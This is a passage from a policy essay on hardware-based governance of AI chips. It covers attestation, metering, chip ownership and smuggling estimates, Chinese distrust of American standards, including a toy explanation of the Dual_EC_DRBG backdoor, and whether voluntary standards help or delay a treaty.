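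They argue that the protection only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most owners in most circumstances. Inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers would increase the risk of getting caught. For a first version, they suggest adapting the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Someone may be able to defeat one old-fashioned seal, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals across much of a data centre unnoticed.

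Sealed enclosures would make repairs difficult. Meta's developers reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians could not open an enclosure, it would need spare chips inside. Larger enclosures would be quicker to design, but a single break-in would give an attacker access to more chips.

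Petrie and Aarne also guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden for a developer at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required the device, and 20 per cent with strong support from the top. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10 million to $20 million without a regulation and $50 million with one. These rough guesses suggest that even FlexHEG's designers expect voluntary buyers to accept only a much cheaper device.

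Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that their physical protection "might be minimal". They expect US export controls and developers' demand for better protection of their models to drive investment in those versions. Governments could then make a proven design compulsory. Developers' demand fits the commercial record well, because they have good reason to buy an enclosure that protects their models, though they have no similar reason to pay for a meter inside it.

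Petrie and colleagues also point out that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips. A standards body could write one now, and developers who rent space in other companies' data centres would have a reason to ask for it.

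## Which AI chips a voluntary standard would reach

A voluntary standard for sealed chips would help only where designers built it in and owners used it. It could plausibly cover most of the largest training clusters, which matter most to people worried about the most capable AI models. It would miss much of China's computing power, though, and people worried about a rival state care about every chip that state can use, including those it rents abroad. It would also miss almost all of the chips whose holders are hiding them, which are the main concern of export officials and arms inspectors.

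### Who designs and owns the chips

*AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, gives computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an NVIDIA H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. The measure ignores memory and software. NVIDIA's H20, made for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, although it may run trained models better than an H100.

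NVIDIA accounted for about 65 per cent of the computing power that the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon 5 per cent each and Huawei 3 per cent. Google has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. A standard therefore needs the agreement of more designers than it did two years ago, though still only a few.

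Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled or rented chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

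*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older and better-known split, with about three quarters for the United States and about 15 per cent for China. Gomes (2026) still uses it in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The older split compares the performance of large computer clusters by country, while the newer one covers chip sales and assigns each chip to the company that owns it, wherever the chip is. The difference between 15 and 5 per cent therefore does not simply reflect a fall in China's share.

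The table shows the main groups of AI chip holders around the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents unless marked otherwise. The Chinese figures, except those for smuggling, come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and most of the others come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Holder | Approximate size | Who could bring in a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 71% of the world total | The hyperscalers, as buyers and sometimes as designers |
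| Smaller clouds, and developers with their own data centres | CoreWeave 850,000; xAI 550,000; dozens of smaller firms | NVIDIA, lenders and customers |
| "Sovereign AI" projects | 15% of NVIDIA's 2025 data-centre revenue | NVIDIA and the governments that back them |
| Chinese firms with legally imported chips | 460,000 | NVIDIA, for future sales |
| Chinese firms with Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | Huawei and other Chinese designers |
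| Chinese firms renting chips abroad | 1 million, owned by other groups in the table | The cloud company |
| Buyers of smuggled chips | 660,000 | Nobody who deals with them openly |

### The largest training clusters

Since August 2024, the largest AI data centre has belonged at different times to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, and each buys from NVIDIA or designs its own chips. A standard they all agreed on would cover nearly every cluster that could train a frontier model today.

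The companies that train AI models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 600,000. These add up to roughly 30 per cent of the world total of about 20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very few of the chips they used, so Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon or Google would usually have decided whether to switch on a hardware control.

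Having so few owners makes agreement easier, but a single refusal can leave a large share of computing power outside the standard. Google is the hardest case because it designs its own TPUs, runs them and trains its own models on them. TPUs provide about three quarters of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* A hyperscaler can threaten to stop buying from NVIDIA, but no buyer has that leverage over chips Google makes for itself. A company that rents TPUs could ask for attestation to protect its own work, but it would have no reason to ask for a meter on Google's. Amazon is in a similar position with its Trainium chips, and it is not one of Caliptra's founders.

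For the largest clusters, then, the obstacle is willingness. The hyperscalers could adopt any feature they liked within a generation or two of chips.

### Smaller clouds and sovereign buyers

About a quarter of the computing power in NVIDIA's chips belongs to companies other than the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. Most of these companies are too small to bargain with NVIDIA, so they get whatever it puts in the chip. NVIDIA's default settings therefore matter a great deal for them, as Microsoft's did for the Trusted Platform Module. CoreWeave is a partial exception. By one estimate it has cited, it is larger than the next 15 American and European GPU-rental firms combined, but it has borrowed heavily against its chips and so has lenders to satisfy.

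"Sovereign AI" is NVIDIA's marketing term for projects meant to give a country outside the United States its own computing power. Companies own most of these projects, with government support, and NVIDIA names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. A government that pays for independence from American cloud companies will probably dislike a chip that sends reports to an American chipmaker. It might well accept an open specification such as Caliptra if its own agency could run the checks, but running them independently is harder while NVIDIA's certificates all lead back to NVIDIA, as they currently do.

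These customers have a small share of the world's chips but matter a great deal for smuggling, because most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigns to the hyperscalers ended up in China. A purchasing rule that the hyperscalers applied to their own data centres would therefore cover most of the world's computing power but have little effect on the main smuggling routes.

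### Chips available to China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly one seventh of the world total. A second ChinaTalk analyst reached nearly the same number by working from the computing power Chinese AI models require rather than from chip supplies. The range is still wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

About a third of this total is Chinese-made. Huawei accounts for nearly four fifths of that share, and the rest comes from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. An American industry standard would reach these chips only if their designers chose to adopt it, and Beijing may have reasons to stop them.

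Legal imports make up about 16 per cent. NVIDIA sold most of them before its Blackwell generation, so Fleet Intelligence's attestation check does not cover them. A new standard could reach later imports, but there may not be many. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. According to Tom's Hardware, the terms require Chinese customers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep NVIDIA hardware for their operations abroad. A company that obeyed both could not use the chip anywhere. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bernstein forecast that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent.

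Export controls and standards work against each other, because the fewer American chips China buys, the fewer chips in China carry an American security feature.

One could argue that Chinese-made chips are too few to matter. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it will produce about 100 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA.

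That is a strong argument about who will lead in AI, but a weaker one about safety, because a state far behind its rival can still have enough computing power to break an agreement. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024. At 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, the site could reach the commonly proposed training limit of 10²⁵ operations in less than four days.

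### Smuggled chips

The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world total and slightly more than xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate sales, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, and reached a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the likely volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

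The detection rate causes much of the uncertainty. Suppose 100,000 of the listed chips reached China. If investigators catch 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 125,000, but if they catch 10 per cent, it is a million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses 25 per cent as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

The list of missing chips also depends on two cases for almost nine tenths of its total. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, but in the indictment they state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 GPUs. According to press reports, NVIDIA could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been elsewhere.

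| Estimate | Years | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for the black market. CNAS (2025) collected some evidence of its own, finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered this data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

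A standard would put the same controls in smuggled chips, because a B200 in Shenzhen has the same circuits as a B200 in Texas. But the controls are useful only if someone receives evidence from them, and a smuggler will not install the software or answer requests. A missing reply might still help an investigator who knew which chips should be answering, but a voluntary standard does not provide the register of chips or the duty to report that this would require.

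Smuggled chips may be less useful than one would expect from their number. Many dealers sell only dozens a month, and NVIDIA will not repair a large cluster of them. ChinaTalk is unsure how many could work together in a big training run.

The estimates also show how hard it would be to start a treaty, because inspectors would need a list of existing chips to check against. Epoch AI's low and high figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. Investigators could begin with the seller's records in this case, but inspectors could not do that for chips that a state had made itself and never declared.

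### How fast a new feature would spread

AI chips are selling so fast that most of the installed base is always new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the installed base grows at the same rate, each unit of computing power today becomes 2.5 units in a year. If every new chip has the feature, it covers 1.5 of those 2.5 units, or 60 per cent. After *n* years the share is

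share covered = *c* × (1 − 1/2.5^*n*)

where *c* is the fraction of new computing power that complies.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Computing power without the feature, if it takes 4 years to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold, all new chips comply | 60% | 84% | 94% | 39 times today's total |
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold, 70% comply | 42% | 59% | 66% | 39 times |
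| Growth slows now to 1.5-fold, all comply | 53% | 74% | 84% | 10 times |
| Sales stay at today's level, all comply | 48% | 65% | 73% | 5 times |

The table assumes that owners retire no chips and switch the feature on, and that compliance starts on a single day. Retiring old chips would raise the percentages, unless the chips were resold. Epoch AI's figure for the installed base grew 2.6-fold in a year, which supports the assumption that the installed base grows as fast as sales.

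The percentages refer to computing power. They would be lower if they counted chips, because new chips are more powerful than old ones. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 per cent while their computing power doubled.

Slower growth in chip sales would reduce adoption less than one might expect. Even if sales stopped growing now, chips with the feature would provide almost half of all computing power within a year, because much of the present stock is recent. If the feature were late, slower growth would also help a great deal, since fewer chips would be sold without it.

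The 70 per cent case is close to what would happen if only the five hyperscalers complied. After three years the standard would cover about two thirds of the world's computing power, but the computing power outside it would have grown to 5.4 times today's total because everyone else would have kept buying too. Persuading the chip designers would be better than persuading the buyers, if it can be done. If NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon put the feature in everything they made and it stayed on, coverage would be about 91 per cent, based on sales shares in late 2025.

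Coverage of 94 per cent can also be misleading, because the other 6 per cent would be every AI chip that exists today. Someone planning to cheat would have three years' notice to collect those chips.

These calculations start when the feature ships. Attestation already ships, and Blackwell chips, which NVIDIA has sold since the end of 2024, probably make up most of its installed base by now. The delay with attestation comes from owners who have not switched it on. Reliable metering is much further off. Ansari uses an estimate from Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Counting from today, metering would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At current growth, the world's stock of chips without a meter would be about 4 times today's by the end of development if that took 18 months, and 39 times if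 it took four years.

I would not take the figure of 39 seriously as a forecast. It assumes the present boom will last four more years, even though spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The four years for deployment look pessimistic by comparison, since the table's first row would reach 97 per cent in that time. But the table assumes that every designer complies on the same day, which is unlikely for a feature customers have not asked for.

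Ansari instead concludes that the delay could leave a standard's backers with more old chips to deal with and more manufacturers to persuade. Hardware controls are practical partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, and there may be more such companies by the time a meter is ready.

### Rented chips and training across many sites

Two problems would remain even if every chip in the world had a working control, and a treaty would have them as well.

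Chinese companies can rent AI chips in other countries' data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that this gives them access to about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than they have from any other source. Its range is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it calls this the most uncertain part of its total. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These rented chips could pass every check described so far, including one on their location.

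The delay in sending data between countries seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk says it probably does. Training needs very fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers giving the instructions can be thousands of kilometres away. Delay would matter if a company tried to combine the Johor cluster with one in China.

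Information about the customer is missing. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk wants a "know your customer" rule, like the one that makes banks check who is opening an account. Ansari thinks one cloud company could do this fairly easily. But a customer whom one company turns away can go to another, or divide the work among several.

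A treaty would also have to specify which country's limit a chip's operations count against. If a Chinese company trains a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the operations could count against the limit of any of the three countries. Without a rule agreed in advance, each country might leave the others to count them.

The other problem is that developers can spread training across many sites. If a developer spread 100,000 H100s over 20 buildings, each building would draw about 6 megawatts before cooling, which is much harder to spot than a single site drawing 125. Each building could also stay under a limit that applied to a single cluster or cloud company. Software trained on research data, such as MIT's Supercloud dataset, has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, Ansari notes that it becomes less accurate when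 the training is spread over several providers.

Google has said it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres connected by its own fast network. Developers have so far trained only much smaller models over ordinary internet connections, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. A meter on each chip would still count correctly in either case, but somebody would have to know which chips were working on the same model and add up their readings. States could agree to share those readings, but competing cloud companies would be unlikely to do so under a voluntary standard, because they treat their customers' workloads as confidential. Neither arrangement would cover chips without meters, and a developer could hide part of the work on them.

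## Whether rival states would accept the same standard

Chinese chip designers could adopt a common standard for AI chips only if Beijing let them. American companies would write most of it, so a foreign government might see it as a means of American control, whatever its terms. NVIDIA and Huawei both belong to the association that wrote SPDM, an attestation protocol, which supporters of industry standards can cite as a precedent. But SPDM only sets the format of the messages, and a hardware control also requires a government to trust the chip that sends them and the company that installed its key.

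The distrust is mutual. US agencies generally cannot contract with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, so they would hardly accept a signed report that traced back to a Huawei key.

### China's own security module

China has already faced this choice with the Trusted Platform Module, a security standard for PCs. In 2007 its cryptography regulator began to treat the module as a core encryption product, according to *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, an entry in the trade restrictions database of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. Such products needed a Chinese certificate, which in practice only Chinese-owned companies could get, so foreign companies could no longer make or sell the module in China.

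The Chinese alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module, does much the same job. The Chinese standard *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) defines it as hardware that performs cryptographic operations and has protected storage. The design also relies on the same three functions of measuring software, storing keys and reporting the results. The regulator issued tests for the module's interface in *Trusted cryptography module interface compliance* (November 2012).

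The clearest technical difference between Chinese and Western cryptography is the choice of algorithms. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) lists the main Chinese algorithms alongside their Western competitors.

| Purpose | Western algorithm | Chinese algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | ECDSA P-256 | SM2 |
| Hashes, used to measure software | SHA-256 | SM3 |
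| Encryption | AES-128 | SM4 |

TPM 2.0 supports all three Chinese algorithms. A TPM 2.0 module can record the same boot sequence with both SHA-256 and SM3, so one design could serve buyers in both countries. China kept its own module anyway, and *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023) still refers to the module's interface and to SM2.

China has since relaxed its rules. National Law Review's *China Revises Proposals on Regulation of Commercial Encryption* (2017) reports that the State Council began removing approval requirements in September 2017. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that Beijing had "considerably liberalized" commercial cryptography. Certification is now officially voluntary, although banks still need certified products, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The certification list has included trusted modules since 2022.

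The 2007 rule excluded foreign companies as well as foreign algorithms, so adding SM2 to the international standard would not have been enough to readmit those companies. China took a similar approach to wireless networks. ECIPE lists an unpublished requirement, in force since 2009, that all wireless equipment support WAPI, a Chinese security standard, although an international standard already existed.

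The international 4G standard included a Chinese algorithm, ZUC, but China's industry ministry announced informally in early 2012 that the country's 4G networks could use only Chinese algorithms. The standard was flexible enough that phone makers could still build one product supporting both Chinese and foreign algorithms, so the market didn't split despite the governments' disagreement. AI chips could likewise support both kinds of algorithm for attestation, but this would work only if Beijing were willing to buy the chips.

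### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had let NVIDIA resume selling it about two weeks earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Its reasons included American calls for tracking features, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) connected the summons to the tracking bill that Representative Bill Foster had backed in May. Congress had not voted on the bill, and NVIDIA had designed the H20 before the bill existed, but the bill had already given Chinese officials a reason, or an excuse, to be suspicious of the chip.

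The regulator asked for an explanation and documents under China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty. NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

A few days later NVIDIA published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also rejected a comparison with features that find or wipe a lost phone, because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

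That distinction is now harder to rely on. Less than 16 months after the denial, NVIDIA said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign GPU-rental companies. The service is not a kill switch, but a buyer who accepted it because it was optional would have reason to feel misled.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August 2025 sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

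### From the H20 to the H200

On 13 January 2026 the United States said it would consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The conditions included third-party testing and protection against remote access by prohibited users (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing also had to allow the imports. In July a US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

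China then let in small batches of Nvidia's H200 chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile equals roughly a fifth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025.

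Fear of a backdoor does not explain this very well. If Chinese officials believed that NVIDIA could spy on its chips or turn them off, they would be unlikely to want the country's leading AI companies to train models on them. Yet Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that Beijing planned to allow limited purchases to ease a training bottleneck while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which would help Chinese chipmakers but would not make the chips safer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards.

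China seems to care at least as much about protecting its chipmakers as about security. That is a bigger obstacle to a common standard than security concerns are, because better engineering could reduce the fear of backdoors but would not make China want to depend on American suppliers.

Relations have not improved since. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing had already denounced the plan to add three chip measures to the US defence bill in July. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because the chips could be diverted to China. A Chinese spokesperson called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). NVIDIA's forecast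 for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG

Foreign governments also have a technical reason to suspect American standards. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency and relied on two fixed constants. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the method's output.

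A toy version shows how this works. It replaces the real generator's elliptic curve with ordinary powers, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. From a hidden state *s*, the generator does two things:

output = 5^*s*

next state = 10^*s*

If the state is 18, the output is 6 and the next state is 9, so the next output will be 11. The constants 5 and 10 have a hidden relationship, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. An attacker who knows this can find the next state by cubing the output, because (5^*s*)³ is the same as (5³)^*s*, which is 10^*s*, where *s* is the current state. Here, 6 cubed is 216, which leaves 9. The attacker can then calculate every later output, including any that the computer uses as a secret key.

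Anyone could find the secret number 3 by trial and error. The real secret number is far too large to find that way, so only the person who chose the constants would be likely to know it. The real generator also leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

NIST kept the generator in its standard after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. NIST then advised against using it, and in April 2014 removed it from its draft revision of the standard. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept the secret number.

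Suspicion can also be misplaced. In the 1970s the NSA influenced part of the DES encryption standard without explaining why, and critics feared a hidden weakness. About 15 years later, academics discovered a new attack, and it emerged that this part protected DES against it. The agency had also supported a short key, which did weaken DES. Outsiders could not tell from the published design which unexplained choices were helpful.

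### Open designs, national keys and shared control

One reply is to use open designs that anyone can inspect. Aarne and Petrie think non-profit open-source projects such as Caliptra could avoid many of the problems of commercial security chips if governments or philanthropists gave them more money. But Dual_EC_DRBG was also public, and although this let two outsiders find the danger within about 14 months, they could not tell from the design whether anyone had the secret number.

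Aarne and Petrie propose that a standard's sponsors should have to justify each design choice to a rival state. Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have failed this test, because its sponsors would have had to show where its constants came from. NIST's standard did describe a way for users to generate their own constants, but using it was optional.

Another reply is to let each country choose its own algorithms and keys. SPDM and TPM 2.0 already allow for Chinese algorithms. Keys are harder, because NVIDIA installs the key that identifies each GPU. A Chinese agency could issue its own certificate for that key when the chip arrived, so Chinese customers would not need the one from NVIDIA. But if NVIDIA had secretly kept a copy of the key, it could still impersonate the chip. A chip could instead generate a new key after import, though the agency would have to be sure that the chip had done so.

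Joint testing could provide some of that assurance, but neither country's existing system would be enough. In 2015 only the Chinese regulator could test products for its scheme, according to Li and Liu. A panel of eight to ten experts heard the manufacturer explain the design, watched a demonstration, and usually reached a result in four days. Under FIPS 140, the manufacturer chooses and pays an American-accredited laboratory. Rival states would need a laboratory where both could choose the tests, and companies would have to give it valuable secrets. Companies have resisted such demands before, for example when China wanted source code from suppliers of sensitive systems.

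States could also require several parties to approve any change to the rules, as in FlexHEG's proposed system of approvers. Caliptra already has such a voting rule, but all four voting companies are American. Giving Huawei a vote might make the standard more acceptable to the Chinese government but much less acceptable to the US government.

### What an open design cannot show about a finished chip

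A published design does not prove that the chip in a customer's server matches it. Caliptra would take up only a tiny part of an H100, and NVIDIA does not publish the design of the rest. An open root of trust might give accurate evidence about the firmware even if there were a kill switch elsewhere on the chip.

A state that had the complete design would still have to worry about tampering at the factory. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed a sabotaged version of the random-number generator in Intel's processors. They changed the electrical properties of a few transistors without adding any or moving a wire. The altered circuit would look normal under an optical microscope and pass the standard tests, but the keys it generated could have only 32 bits of randomness instead of 128. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but inspecting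 a chip with 80 billion transistors this way is slow.

If every chip had the same flaw, a laboratory that knew what to look for could find it by taking apart a single chip. But if a manufacturer altered only one chip in a thousand, the buyer would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At $25,000 each, destroying them would cost $75 million, plus the cost of the laboratory work.

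Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the device so that no one has to trust a single manufacturer. It would contain a processor from each bloc and two enclosures, one inside the other, with each bloc making one. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, because it would want them to be hard to break.

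They think that doubling the security parts might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, and that this would not be fatal. It might be fatal to a voluntary standard, though, since Petrie and Aarne guess that even 1 to 2 per cent would be a burden.

### What a treaty can offer in return

A treaty that relied on American chips for evidence would meet the same distrust. But negotiators can offer a government something for accepting the risk, such as access to better chips or the right to inspect its rival's data centres, neither of which a standards body controls.

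The H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that offering China access to older chips would do little to win its agreement to a standard. Access to newer chips may be a stronger incentive. A person familiar with the Chinese market told Reuters that dealers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, over three times the price of an H200 server. But those are prices that companies might pay, and Beijing has already held back chips that its companies want.

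Rival states may find inspection easier to accept, because neither side would have to use the other's hardware. American inspectors could bring their own power meters to a data centre full of Huawei chips, and Chinese inspectors could do the same in Texas. Each side would still have to let a rival into its most valuable buildings, but it could end the visits if the rival stopped admitting its inspectors.

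Countries with few AI chips have less to bargain with. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Gomes wants a multilateral body with some of the IAEA's functions and sees chip attestation as one of its tools. Such a body could give these countries a say in the rules, although they would still depend on chips designed elsewhere.

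## Whether standards prepare the way for a treaty or delay it

Chipmakers are writing security standards now, while a multilateral body like the one Gomes wants would take years to negotiate. Governments could use both standards and a treaty, but starting with a standard might make a later treaty either easier or less likely.

A standard could prepare the way for a treaty by establishing chip identities, protocols and inspection practices that diplomats later build on. Shipping developed roughly this way, since private societies were inspecting ships long before the main safety convention relied on their rules. But a standard could also delay a treaty. Companies might adopt a mild one, voters and legislators might conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, and the weak design might stay in use for years.

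### Building up in layers

Ansari thinks governments should start with national rules, because the tools already exist or nearly do. Agreements between two states would come next. A treaty among many states would come last, because it depends on the least mature controls. Countries could coordinate their national rules without a treaty, as they do against money laundering, by agreeing on common standards and reviewing one another's compliance.

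Ansari argues that waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap while AI improves quickly, and wants international work on chip registries and hardware security specifications to begin now. But the bottom layer of this plan is law, not voluntary action. Ansari says the plan follows the same order as nuclear arms control, but this is only partly true. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, so states don't always need a two-party deal before a wider one.

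There is little time to spare. Ansari suggests that by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chip manufacturing could no longer be concentrated enough to impose new features. The earliest a reliable compute meter could be in wide use is also about 2032.

Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, give industry a larger role. They imagine companies using early versions in real data centres, which would expose the flaws, and governments then requiring the design for sensitive work. If a serious incident later persuaded the major powers to negotiate, they could build on equipment already in many data centres. They could show each other the designs and take sample components apart to check that they matched.

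Petrie and colleagues admit that this inherited system would "not be entirely trustworthy". They see it as a stopgap while an international body oversees a better one. To get companies started, they suggest that governments create demand in three ways:

- Export rules could require location checks, encryption for models that run in less trusted countries, and a way for chips to wipe themselves if a foreign government seizes them.
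- Security standards for data centres, such as FedRAMP, could require tamper protection and attestation.
- Government buyers could require the same features for high-security uses, as long as this did not seriously hamper their purchasing.

Petrie and colleagues say the lack of a standard for tamper protection is often the bottleneck, because an official can hardly write such protection into a contract if nobody has defined a test for it. This is a good reason to write standards early, even if few companies are likely to adopt them voluntarily. Their export measures are less dependable because they were modelled on the January 2025 framework, which the Commerce Department soon abandoned.

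Gomes thinks the main obstacle to hardware controls is adoption rather than feasibility. Ansari's ratings seem to contradict this, but the main obstacle probably depends on the control. Attestation works, but many owners leave it off, while nobody has built a meter that its owner couldn't tamper with.

Gomes proposes publicly funded pilots on the next generation of chips, voluntary at first and with public audits, while governments begin negotiating a multilateral framework. Negotiating at the same time would make it harder to use the pilots as a reason to wait. Gomes expects chipmakers to prefer one international standard to many national ones. In poorer countries, development banks could pay for pilots in health systems, farm advice services and education. However, a hospital would not be hiding a frontier training run, so a successful pilot there would show that the equipment works but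 not that it could detect cheating.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In October 1989 the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a large voluntary programme with ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution and worker safety. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to take part, but each set its own targets and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. When King and Lenox examined the programme's first years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

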